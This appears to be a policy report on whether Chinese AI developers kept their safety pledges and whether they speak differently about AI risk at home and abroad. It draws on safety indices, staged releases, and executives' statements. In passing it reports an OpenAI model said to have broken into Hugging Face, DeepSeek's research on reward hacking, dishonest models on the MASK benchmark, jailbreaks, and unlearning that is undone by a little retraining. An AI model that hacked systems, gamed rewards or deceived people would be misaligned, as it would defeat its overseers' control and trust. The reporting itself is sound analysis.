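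American companies argued publicly for a system of this kind. Amodei asked the Security Council for one three days after Bessent's announcement, and Altman asked for secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure could share new threats. No Chinese developer is known to have commented publicly on the proposal, although it could require Chinese companies to disclose their own failures.

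Chinese companies may be discussed in the dialogue before they take part in it. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, expects later meetings to cover more sensitive matters such as distillation. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba would then depend on Chinese officials to answer accusations about the companies' conduct. Bessent said the next meeting might come in two months, which would have been around 20 November. It is uncertain whether it took place by early December, or whether either government has planned a role for companies in it.

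## Whether the signatories kept their promises

Zhipu and MiniMax signed both the Seoul commitments and the Chinese industry pledge. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent signed only the Chinese pledge, and Moonshot signed neither. Failing to publish a safety framework, for example, would therefore break a promise Zhipu made, but for DeepSeek it would only fall short of good practice.

### Five things to look for

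Outsiders can look for a safety framework, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, an identifiable safety team and safety reports on new models. The Seoul commitments address all five, while the Chinese pledge leaves out the framework and outside testing.

The table shows the public record as of early December 2026. "None known" means there is no public evidence, but a company may do more in private.

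| Company | Own safety framework | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Outside testing | Safety team | Safety reports on new models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | None, but it co-wrote general guidance | Hacking scores for GLM-5.3 | Security partners, before the release of GLM-5.3's weights | No published structure | Announcement of GLM-5.3's risks and staged release |
| DeepSeek | None | None known for its 2026 models | British institute and CAICT, on released models | None known | Paper on R1 in 2025, work on agents in 2026 |
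| Alibaba | None | Some disclosure of misaligned behaviour | CAICT, on coding models | Qwen team and group security team | Some |
| Moonshot | None known | No known results, but it says it reduced hacking ability | British and American testers, on Kimi K3 | None known | Announcement on Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| MiniMax | None known | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Tencent | None known | None known | None known | None known | None known |

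MiniMax and Tencent have the thinnest records. *Red Lines* (2026), an American think tank's study of seven Chinese developers, covers both, but it examines the threat that Chinese models pose to American national security, not the companies' promises. The gap is more serious for MiniMax because it promised a framework under the Seoul commitments.

### What the companies disclosed in July 2025

In the only known round of public reporting on the Chinese pledge, 18 of the 22 signatories described their safety practices under its six promises. An outsider can check whether a disclosure names a responsible leader or describes a test procedure. It is much harder to check whether staff ran the tests, how hard they tried to break the model, and whether a bad result ever delayed a release. Checking these things would require test results for particular models or an inspector with access to the company.

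CAICT may know more than the public from the details it had requested that March, but its later report does not grade the disclosures. Its proposal to test whether they are true suggests that nobody had yet verified them systematically. CAICT also wrote the pledge, so it has an interest in reporting a good response.

CAICT's own tests partly check whether the signatories kept their promises. In July 2025, it rated 11 of 15 coding models as medium or high risk. These ratings don't prove that Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek neglected their promises, because the Chinese pledge allows a developer to release a model after testing it and finding weaknesses. But they do show that a company's safety procedures are weak evidence that its models are safe.

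### The 2025 verdict on the Seoul commitments

Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in AI Frontiers in October 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. This was clearly true of Zhipu, which had missed the commitments' only deadline. It was a little harsh on MiniMax and 01.AI, which had signed three days before that deadline, but they have since had almost two years to comply.

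The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, still found no published framework at Zhipu, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Zhipu then took two steps towards meeting its commitments, one with a new model in August and one with a document in November.

### Zhipu delays a model

On 14 August 2026 Zhipu warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Zhipu then widened access through its own service, and finally published the full weights.

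eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights. The article also describes a public ledger that Zhipu launched with GLM-5.3, which lists 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. The projects' maintainers can check the entries, which makes the ledger better evidence than a general assurance. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu also published the model's scores on two tests of hacking ability, CyberGym and ExploitBench.

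The procedure resembles the one in the Seoul commitments, except that it lacked a threshold. Zhipu is not known to have said beforehand which result would make it withhold the weights, so outsiders can't tell whether any result from the two weeks could have prevented the release. The published scores cover hacking but not biological weapons or loss of control.

The restrictions were also temporary, and anyone can now download GLM-5.3. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI objects to releasing dangerous capabilities openly at all. He argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that hospitals cannot change their tactics within a week, as ransomware gangs can. If so, a two-week delay gives many defenders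 too little time.

### A framework with Zhipu's name on it

In November 2026 Zhipu and Concordia AI published guidance on managing the risks of open-weight models. Three of the eight contributors work at Zhipu. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) adapts a Shanghai AI Laboratory framework that uses red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines for early warnings.

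A developer who followed the guidance would consider four things together: where people will run the model, who might abuse it, what it can do and how well society could withstand the harm. The model's capabilities include whatever a well-resourced group could get out of it by training it further. Asking the model ordinary questions reveals only some of these capabilities, so the developer should attack its own model by retraining it or editing its weights. Because an open release can't be undone, the developer should also set a lower threshold for calling a capability dangerous than it would for a closed model.

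The result puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone. The developer may release the weights of a green model in full. It should restrict or stage the release of a yellow model, for example by giving access only to vetted researchers. It should suspend the release of a red model until the model has been evaluated again.

Zhipu would meet much of its Seoul commitment if it adopted these rules as its own. However, the text makes recommendations to developers in general and contains no promise by Zhipu to follow them. It also does not name the people at Zhipu who would decide that a model is red.

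Tse and colleagues also leave loss of control out of their list of risks, although the red lines they borrow include it. They see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. This is defensible in a supplement about openness, but Zhipu's own framework would have to cover severe risks from its models whether or not openness adds to them. The strict verdict of 2025 therefore still applies, although Zhipu is much closer to compliance than it was.

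### Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek

Moonshot did not sign a pledge, but its limits on Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability are a more specific safety measure than most signatories are known to have taken. It announced the limits before publishing the model's weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

Outsiders could test this claim by comparing K3.1 Pro with the previous model, Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that British and American testers gave K3 an overall score of 32.2 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. If K3.1 Pro is better than K3 at most tasks but no better on these tests, Moonshot's measures probably worked.

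Testers would also have to check whether the reduction lasts. Developers can train a model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but the knowledge often remains hidden in the weights. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on as few as ten unrelated examples undid the effects of leading unlearning methods. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has a more lasting effect. It is unclear which method Moonshot used.

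Alibaba has a stronger claim to have kept the Chinese pledge's promise of a safety team. According to the index, both its Qwen team and the group's security team work on safety, and it discloses more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour (behaviour their makers did not intend). Concordia AI noted in October 2026 that ByteDance, which signed the pledge through its cloud arm, has a new safety department.

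DeepSeek's best-known safety disclosure dates from September 2025, when it published a paper on its R1 model in *Nature*, together with a safety evaluation. It had released R1 that January, less than four weeks after signing the Chinese pledge. Drawing on the paper, Tse and colleagues warn that if someone gets past R1's refusals, its better reasoning makes harmful instructions more practical. Downstream users can also weaken its protections by training it further.

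Few Chinese developers have put such a warning through peer review, and Tse and colleagues list the paper among examples of good practice. But it appeared eight months after the model became available to download. Signatories pledged to run attack tests before a release, and a paper published afterwards can't show that the results affected the decision. In 2026 DeepSeek worked on "reward hacking", in which an agent exploits a loophole to score well on a task without completing it. This research is relevant to loss of control, but it isn't a policy on when to hold back a model.

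Outsiders can test some models without the company's help, so those tests don't show whether the company supports outside testing. NIST (2026), the American standards institute, evaluated Zhipu's GLM-5.2 after its public release. It found the model potentially more resistant to jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals, than other Chinese open models it had evaluated. But people who run an open model on their own computers can bypass its safeguards even if it resists jailbreaks. Zhipu deserves some credit for the safeguards but not for the test. Its use of security partners before releasing GLM-5.3 is better evidence that it takes outside testing seriously.

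### Compliance outside China

Elmgren, Singer and Guest also wrote that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy worldwide, and it still is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counted twelve developers with published frameworks that December. Mistral signed in Seoul, but the 2026 index still recommends that it publish a full framework. Elon Musk's xAI has a framework, but the index found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

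According to the Future of Life Institute, the leading American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached certain red lines. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

The Chinese signatories never published the required document. Several American signatories published it and then loosened its most demanding part. The American record is easier to criticise because anyone can compare the old and new versions, but it is still better for outsiders, who know at least roughly what those companies test for and who makes the decisions.

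### What the AI Safety Index scores

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI and grades developers twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, it gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in each area, and the institute averaged the grades on the American scale, which runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. Anthropic and Meta are included here for comparison.

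| Area | Anthropic | Meta | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 2.66 (C+) | 1.32 (D+) | 0.88 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | 0.47 (F) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | D+ | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | D- | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C- | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | D+ | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D+ | D | D | D- |

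Two companies from outside China, xAI and Mistral, also failed, and Mistral came last. In the previous edition, from December 2025, Zhipu and DeepSeek each received a D and Alibaba a D-. The institute has since added indicators on serious incidents and military use, which may partly explain the two declines. The difference of 0.01 between Zhipu and Alibaba is negligible.

The Chinese companies' most damaging grade is the F in risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside testers. They did better on current harms, where Zhipu and Alibaba scored higher than Meta. That category includes watermarking and user privacy, which are closer to Chinese regulators' concerns than tests for biological weapons are.

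The method probably undercounts some Chinese evidence. Its indicators for voluntary commitments include the Seoul pledge, a G7 reporting scheme, a European code of practice and the institute's own statement on superintelligence, but not the Chinese industry pledge. A Chinese company could keep all six promises in that pledge and receive no direct credit on those indicators. Foreign experts know about the pledge, since the International AI Safety Report 2026 mentions it, according to China Daily.

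Some grades may be lower because some companies did not answer the institute's survey, which asked about practices they had not made public. Zhipu completed it but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). For those two, the reviewers had to rely on public material, which does not normally include what a company shows the Cyberspace Administration before launching a chatbot. The model safety benchmarks come from Stanford, the Center for AI Safety and the TrustLLM project, and do not include CAICT's tests.

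The reviewers did consider Chinese regulation, however. One of them, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing. For the earlier edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers commended practices that Chinese rules require. In 2026 the institute wrote that the ratings of all three Chinese companies "largely" reflected their regulatory environment rather than their own leadership. It called leaving everything to government guidance "complete passivity", which fits what Graylin and colleagues heard in Shanghai about safety as a compliance duty.

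Full access to Chinese filings would probably improve the grades for governance and information sharing. It would improve the risk assessment grade less, because the mandatory tests deal mainly with political content. The June cut-off matters more for Zhipu, since it excluded the delay of GLM-5.3 and the November guidance. The index does not cover Moonshot, MiniMax or Tencent.

### What Concordia AI's monitoring scores

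Concordia AI tests the models themselves, so its scores depend less on what companies choose to publish or in which language. Its first report covered 15 developers in the third quarter of 2025. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that only 40 percent of models scored above 80 for their safeguards and 20 percent scored below 60, on a scale where higher is safer. Only Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT families stayed above 80 across all the tests, so no Chinese developer's models did.

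Results on honesty were worse. On the MASK benchmark, four models scored above 80, while 30 percent of models scored below 50. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early sign of loss-of-control risk.

The trend since then is mixed. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. These findings cover the whole industry, so they don't show that Chinese developers in particular got worse.

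A good score doesn't prove that a company kept its promises, because a model may refuse harmful requests even if its developer has no emergency plan. A bad score can also understate how safe a chatbot is, if the test leaves out the filters that the company runs around the model to satisfy regulators. Leaving them out is right for open-weight models, because the filters don't come with the download.

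Concordia AI's independence is also in question now that it writes guidance with Zhipu. The partnership gives it a better view of how Zhipu works, but also a reason to be lenient if it rates Zhipu's models.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory did more without signing

Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose red and yellow lines Zhipu's guidance borrows, signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the Chinese pledge. Yet the framework it published in July 2025 goes further than the Chinese pledge. If a model crosses a red line, the framework requires suspending development, deployment or both, which is close to the promise to stop in the Seoul commitments. None of the 18 models in the first round of tests crossed a red line, though some were in the yellow zone.

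AI Frontiers reported that the laboratory used Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's testing software, which makes the work easier for foreign evaluators to understand and repeat. Its February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, added 17 difficult scenarios for autonomous cyberattacks and a method for finding and repairing flaws automatically. Version 2.0 of the framework followed in July.

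No Chinese company has a comparable public record. The laboratory can publish results more easily because many of the models it tests belong to others. If it puts an Alibaba model in the yellow zone, Alibaba bears the commercial cost. But the laboratory cannot delay a company's release, so its results are no substitute for the companies' own promises.

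## Whether companies say abroad what they do not say at home

Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance signed the Beijing red-line statement in March 2024. The newsletter AI Safety in China noted at the time that neither had previously expressed major concerns about the risks of frontier AI. This fits the suspicion that Chinese executives save their warnings for foreign scientists, but Zhipu's leaders have since said a good deal about superintelligence in Chinese, and most other companies have said very little in any language.

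### Four hypotheses

Each of the following hypotheses predicts different evidence:

- Companies tailor their safety talk to foreigners. An executive would then warn about loss of control or biological weapons abroad but not in Chinese interviews from the same months, or would make bigger promises abroad.
- Companies repeat the official line everywhere. Their wording would stay close to government speeches whatever the audience, and would change soon after the speeches did.
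- Executives who speak about safety abroad already speak the same way at home. Their Chinese interviews and letters would name the same dangers and propose the same remedies.
- Most companies say little anywhere. Silence at home would then go with silence abroad.

More than one of these can be true of the same company. It might, for example, repeat the official line on open source and say nothing to anyone about biological weapons.

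Chinese officials' remarks to foreigners help identify the official line. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects such remarks. It was published by MIRI, an American institute that wants a halt to superintelligence development and was looking for encouraging statements. In 2023 China's UN ambassador told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in January 2025 against reckless competition among countries. Loss of control was therefore an acceptable subject for Chinese speakers abroad well before Xi raised it in Shanghai. MIRI quotes officials and academics, but no company executive.

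At home, officials may put other dangers first. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) summarises an essay on six categories of AI risk that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published in September 2026. Chen began with political security and warned that a convincing fake involving a senior leader could trigger unrest. Chen's remedies included stronger Party leadership and tighter control of online information, but not slower development. A company that followed this line would talk about human control, openness and stability, and would not ask anyone to stop building more powerful models.

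### Matching the statements

A fair test compares what the same person said about the same risk at home and abroad, within about six months. If that person spoke about it in only one setting, a colleague's statement can serve as a weaker substitute. The time limit matters because models improve quickly, and an executive who became worried about cyberattacks in 2026 may have been reacting to what new models can do.

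This section compares what companies say to three audiences. Statements to foreign audiences include those in foreign governments' press releases and international petitions. International events in China, such as the Shanghai conference or the Wuzhen summit, have a mixed audience. Companies reach the domestic audience through Chinese-language interviews, letters, their own posts and stock-exchange filings. The filings are the least clearly domestic of these, since those in Hong Kong also address foreign investors.

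What executives say also depends on what they are asked. A journalist who asks about a new product will get answers about the product, so a lack of warnings in that interview is weak evidence about the executive's views.

Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a former head of the software company Kingsoft, has addressed safety spending before both international and Chinese audiences. Zhang signed the Beijing statement, which asks developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. At a roundtable that a Chinese media platform published about two weeks later, Zhang supported spending at least 10 or 15 percent, according to AI Safety in China. Zhang spoke openly to the Chinese audience about the danger, even mentioning human extinction, but asked for a much smaller share of research budgets.

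A simpler explanation than tailoring is that two dozen people had to agree on the Beijing text, and Zhang may have preferred a lower figure all along. Joint statements are therefore only a rough guide to what each signatory would say alone. This also applies to company executives, whose best-known safety statements abroad are mostly joint ones.

### Zhipu's record up to its stock market listing

Zhipu offers the most material for this comparison, because Zhang Peng and the founder, Tang Jie, have signed several international texts, including the red-line statements and the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence.

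The early signatures are the best evidence that companies tailor what they say to their audience. AI Safety in China, whose publisher closely follows Chinese experts' remarks on AI risk, knew of no earlier major warning by Zhang about frontier AI. Two months later, Tech Monitor reported to foreign readers Zhipu's stronger promise in Seoul to stop work on products whose risks it could not reduce. Zhipu is not known to have explained this promise to a Chinese audience at the time.

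Zhang may instead have become concerned around the time of the Beijing meeting, in which case there would have been no earlier warnings to find. The organisers also published the red-line statement in Chinese, so Zhang could hardly have expected to hide his signature from colleagues and officials at home.

In July 2025 Zhang gave an interview to the Chinese-language Global Times about the new GLM-4.5 model. *智谱GLM-4.5,这款国产旗舰大模型开源成全球焦点* (刘 and 胡) lists the topics discussed as the model's new features, the reasons for releasing it openly and its effect on Chinese AI. Zhang signed the superintelligence statement three months later, so the interview falls within the time limit. But the interview was about a product launch, which makes it too different from the statement to show that Zhang was hiding a concern from Chinese readers.

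Zhipu's prospectus for its January 2026 Hong Kong listing would make a better comparison. Companies must tell investors in a prospectus what could harm the business, and they can face legal trouble if it is misleading. But lawyers tend to list every danger they can think of, so a general warning about AI misuse would reveal little. It would be much more informative if Zhipu had told investors that its chief executive supported a ban on superintelligence, or that the Seoul commitments might one day oblige it to abandon a model. It is not established whether Zhipu did either, so the comparison with Zhang's signature is inconclusive.

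### Tang Jie's letter of July 2026

On 11 July 2026 Tang sent a letter titled "The great wave has arrived" (巨浪已来), whose full text is in *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (Wallstreetcn, 2026). In it he announced a two-year plan called "Touch High", which puts research on artificial general intelligence ahead of quick profits. The plan would fund AI that can carry out very long tasks, teams of autonomous agents, models that train themselves, and safety governance. Tang wrote that he most wanted to stress safety.

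Tang promised that Zhipu would build ethics, social norms and the law into its models' "value function", the part of a system that scores outcomes as better or worse, instead of adding safeguards afterwards. Tang also promised that the company would take an active part in international AI governance and put resources on the scale of ten billion into mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the neurons inside a model produce its decisions.

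Tang also wrote that work on superintelligence must advance together with work on "superalignment", a term OpenAI popularized for making sure that AI far more capable than people still does what they intend. Superalignment has little to do with censorship, but Tang also wants the model's basic axioms to include national laws. Chinese law restricts political content, so a model that Zhipu considers well aligned would have to observe those restrictions.

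The letter is strong evidence against the idea that Zhipu discusses extreme risks only with foreigners. Tang wrote about them at length in Chinese and gave a spending figure, though he did not name a currency or say how much would be cash and how much computing power. If he meant yuan, the figure would be about six times the annualised revenue of Zhipu's model platform, which was 1.7 billion yuan in March 2026. That would be an extraordinary amount for safety research, so either Zhipu is planning a very large programme or Tang was speaking loosely. Zhipu's later accounts may help to show which, if they list the spending separately.

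The letter was effectively public, since Tang addressed it to everyone who cares about the future of AI as well as to his staff, and the Chinese technology site 36Kr obtained it the same day. In *巨浪已来，还是压力已至？* (AI商业评论, 2026), a Chinese business commentator read it as a message to the stock market. Early shareholders had just gained the right to sell some of their shares, and the commentator thought Tang wanted investors to value Zhipu for its chance of reaching general intelligence rather than for this year's profit.

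That reading is persuasive for the plan as a whole but less so for the safety passage, because investors who worry about profits might not welcome a huge bill for interpretability. Tang may also have had regulators in mind, since he wrote that safety determines whether society allows a powerful technology to be used.

Foreign and Chinese readers saw different parts of the letter first. Popa led with Tang's argument that safety comes from sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. A Chinese report, *“巨浪已来”，智谱创始人唐杰内部信曝光* (可, 2026), set out all four areas of work and included the sum for interpretability. If anything, the Chinese report gave its readers more of the safety plan at the start, but journalists, not Zhipu, chose what to put first.

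Zhipu was consistent on openness itself. It made almost the same argument at the World AI Conference six days later, the closest match in the record between what a company said abroad and at home. The argument also fits the official line, but Tang was defending Zhipu's business model, and he wrote before Xi spoke, when government policy on open models was still uncertain.

### Ban superintelligence, or build it carefully?

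Zhipu's statements differ most on what to do about superintelligence. In October 2025, Zhang signed the call for a ban. Nine months later, Tang described the road to superintelligence as open and irreversible. He did not mention a ban or any result that would make Zhipu stop, and he ended by writing that not reaching the summit would be a failure.

Zhang has since taken the same position as Tang. On 9 November 2026 he spoke at a forum on culture and technology in Changsha, a provincial capital far from the usual international venues. According to *张鹏：AI大模型正加速迈向具备泛化能力的通用智能* (王, 何 and colleagues, 2026), he listed the same four tasks and said that superintelligence and superalignment should advance together.

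So Zhang has acknowledged the danger both internationally and to an audience in Changsha, but the remedies differed. The international statement would make developers wait for proof of safety, whereas in Changsha Zhang proposed doing the safety research while building the technology, which would let Zhipu work without interruption.

A similar gap concerns models that improve themselves. The Beijing statement that Zhang signed would forbid any system from improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Tang's letter calls for systems that can rewrite their own code inside a secure test environment, so that the speed of human engineers no longer limits progress. Zhang also told the Changsha forum that AI should keep evolving by itself. Zhipu could argue that its staff would approve each experiment and that the test environment keeps the system contained. The requirement for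 human assistance is harder to reconcile with the plan, which aims to reduce reliance on human engineers.

These comparisons fall well outside the six-month limit. Zhang signed the superintelligence statement thirteen months before the Changsha speech, and in between Zhipu went public and its market value rose about tenfold. He may have changed his mind, or he may feel obliged to promise shareholders rapid progress. Showing that the audience made the difference would require a statement from late 2026 in which Zhang told foreigners to stop, and none is known. He is also not known to have withdrawn his signature.

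Another of Zhang's remarks fits the change of tone. At a panel in Beijing on 23 October 2026, the moderator asked about the limits of AI. In the transcript, *对话智谱、银河通用、光轮、滴普* (甲子光年, 2026), Zhang said that AI researchers, and perhaps all people, have an unconscious urge to "make a god" (造神), something all-knowing and without human weaknesses. In this exchange he described the urge as a longing, not a danger. He was talking about psychology rather than his company's plans, so it would be unfair to treat the remark as a rejection of what he had signed a year before.

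The two men also use different words depending on where they are speaking. In his English comment for the Seoul summit, Zhang wrote of human values and ethical standards. Tang wrote in his letter that AI must also serve the national strategy and help protect national security. In Changsha, "trustworthy" (可信) was the main theme of Zhang's speech, and he connected it with training models on Chinese chips. He meant, at least in part, that no foreign supplier could cut the models off, whereas a foreign safety researcher would probably take the word to mean that a model had passed demanding tests.

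### DeepSeek's staff speak more than its founder

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, rarely speaks in public and is not known to have commented on extreme risks, either in China or abroad. Red Star News (红星新闻) expected DeepSeek to address the Security Council in September 2026 but reported that Liang had no plans to attend.

The company's researchers have said a little more. Chen Deli told Chinese and foreign audiences at the Wuzhen summit, an international event in China, in November 2025 that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society, particularly on jobs. Two months earlier, DeepSeek had published its *Nature* paper on R1, which included a safety evaluation. Chen was worried about what happens if AI works well and replaces people, while a safety evaluation looks for harmful behaviour and misuse. The speech and the paper don't show that DeepSeek says one thing abroad and another at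 home.

Gao Xi's remarks in Wuzhen a year later, on malicious users and risks from AI itself, are closer in subject to the *Nature* paper. They are also consistent with it, although they came fourteen months after it. Chinese readers could find the remarks in the domestic press.

Lee adds that DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks internally without publishing the results. If so, its staff know more about their models' dangers than they have disclosed in either language. That supports the hypothesis of general silence more than the one about foreign audiences. Lee, who works for an American think tank concerned with competition against China, thinks Chinese developers worry more immediately about breaking the rules on political content than about a future catastrophe. This would give a company little reason to discuss extreme risks at home, but it doesn't explain why DeepSeek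 is so quiet abroad.

### Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba and Tencent

Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, spoke about extreme risks at a Beijing conference in June 2024. No Moonshot leader is known to have made a comparable statement to a foreign audience. In this small sample, Moonshot has said more at home than abroad, contrary to the tailoring hypothesis.

MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments in February 2025 and made no known public comment about it. Its founder, Yan Junjie, published a letter on 10 July 2026, the day before Tang's. According to 可, Yan promised to take no pay until the company achieved general intelligence, to give staff shares worth 4 percent of the company over four years, and to support open-source developers with another 1 percent. 可 contrasts Yan's focus on people and money with Tang's focus on technology.

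At a company event in Shanghai in December 2026, Yan gave MiniMax's new M4 model 50 out of 100. Chi and Xu (2026), in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, report that he blamed a shortage of computing power. Yan can evidently be frank about his company's weaknesses, but admitting to a chip shortage is commercially useful because it makes the model's efficiency look more impressive and invites investors to pay for more chips. Yan is not known to have explained, in Chinese or English, what MiniMax has done about its Seoul promises.

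Alibaba's statements at home and abroad loosely match in one case. Liu Dayiheng's concession in Wuzhen about the risks of open models agrees with the Singapore Consensus, to which another Alibaba employee had contributed six months earlier. However, nobody can tell which parts of the Consensus that employee wrote or supported.

Tencent's leaders have made no known statement on extreme risks, either at the summits the company attended or in Chinese media, so their statements abroad and at home cannot be compared.

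### How China answered the calls to slow down

In September 2026 there was an unusual chance to see what Chinese companies would say about the same question at the same time. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing that leading laboratories must improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk agreed within hours, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps, as Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) recounts.

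A Chinese executive who praised the essay's call for caution might have seemed to support its proposed sanctions as well. Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to stop Chinese firms from using restricted chips through data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

Beijing responded within two days. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported the foreign ministry's objections to the proposed curbs. The commerce ministry also criticised the essay. Lee quotes the foreign ministry as calling the idea "fearmongering". Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, but neither government agreed to any slowdown.

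State media then supplied arguments for the official position. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites Chinese experts who saw little difference between Amodei and the American politicians who rejected a pause, and who thought both wanted to contain China. Two days later Global Times accused the American companies of protecting their market dominance, noting that they were buying more computing power, preparing stock market listings and releasing new models while asking for restraint. That is a fair reason to doubt the companies' sincerity, but it doesn't show that their models are safe.

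Commentary outside state media varied more. On 15 September the technology site TMTPost published two contrasting articles. *三巨头罕见停战，人类距离AI失控还有多远* (崔, 2026) took the warnings seriously and argued that AI systems had already begun to escape control. *虽然AI越用越笨，但硅谷已经在劝它放过全人类了* (Hayward, 2026) made fun of them, noting that users were complaining about how stupid GPT-6 could be while Silicon Valley begged it to spare humanity.

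Zhang Hongjiang gave one of the most worried responses. In *专访张宏江* (程, 2026), an interview with the Chinese financial outlet Yicai during a forum in Singapore, he said that AI had probably crossed some of the Beijing red lines when OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face. He was most troubled that nobody had designed the model to do harm. He accepted that if one country stopped, another would catch up, so he wanted international supervision instead of voluntary restraint. He also said that national interests should give way when human survival is at risk.

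A mainstream Chinese outlet published all this in Chinese, so censorship alone is a poor explanation for the companies' silence on the subject. But Zhang Hongjiang is an investor and former executive who, unlike the companies, does not need a regulator's approval to release a model.

The debate continued into December, when Gao Wen, who directs a state laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, reports that Gao would still restrict systems that can exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy, wanted evidence and the market to determine the pace, and wanted incident reporting to be compulsory. The "leaders" in the headline are advisers and academics, and none of those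 quoted runs an AI company.

No leader of a major Chinese developer is known to have answered Amodei publicly. Zhang Peng came closest at the Beijing panel in October. He said that, unlike many Americans, he did not believe the age of general intelligence had arrived, but he was responding to a boast by OpenAI's president about GPT-6 Astra, not to the proposed slowdown. Zhang's speech in Changsha implies that Zhipu would rather continue than pause, but it can't count as a reply to Amodei's September essay because Tang had used nearly the same words in July, before the essay appeared.

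The companies' silence is informative because they could have responded with either hostility or sympathy. If they simply repeated the official line, they could have condemned the essay, as the ministries did, without hurting themselves politically. If they tailored their views to foreigners, some might have expressed sympathy in an English interview. As far as is known, they did neither, which fits the hypothesis that most companies say little anywhere. Washington's recent accusations of copying may have given them another reason to keep quiet.

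### The pairs and the verdicts

The table includes comparisons that fail the test, since a missing statement is also part of the record.

| Company and subject | Abroad, or to an international audience | At home, in Chinese | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu on extreme risks, 2024 | Red-line statement in March, Seoul commitments in May | No earlier major warning known | Fits tailoring, but also a change of mind |
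| Zhipu on superintelligence | Zhang signs a call for a ban, October 2025 | Tang (July 2026) and Zhang (November 2026) want to build it alongside safety research | Same danger, weaker remedy at home, too far apart to blame the audience |
| Zhipu on superintelligence and investors | The same call for a ban | Prospectus for the January 2026 listing | Not established |
| Zhipu on openness | Statement at the Shanghai conference, July 2026 | Tang's letter, July 2026 | Same message |
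| DeepSeek on misuse | *Nature* paper, September 2025 | Gao in Wuzhen, November 2026 | Consistent, but far apart |
| DeepSeek on jobs and society | Chen in Wuzhen, November 2025 | No separate statement known | No evidence |
| Moonshot on extreme risks | None known | Yang in Beijing, June 2024 | No evidence of tailoring |
| MiniMax on severe risks | Seoul commitments, February 2025 | None known | No evidence, because it signed without speaking |
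| Alibaba on open models | Employee's contribution in Singapore, May 2026 | Liu Dayiheng in Wuzhen, November 2026 | Loosely consistent |
| Tencent on extreme risks | None known | None known | No evidence |

Only Zhipu's early signatures clearly fit the hypothesis that companies tailor what they say to foreign audiences, and those signatures have other explanations. Zhipu is also the only company that has made enough statements to support the idea that companies that speak abroad say similar things at home, and its statements match more closely on the dangers than on the remedies. Tencent, MiniMax and DeepSeek's leadership are best described as silent. The official line explains much of what the companies say about openness, but not Tang's promise to spend a fortune on interpretability.

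### What the test can miss

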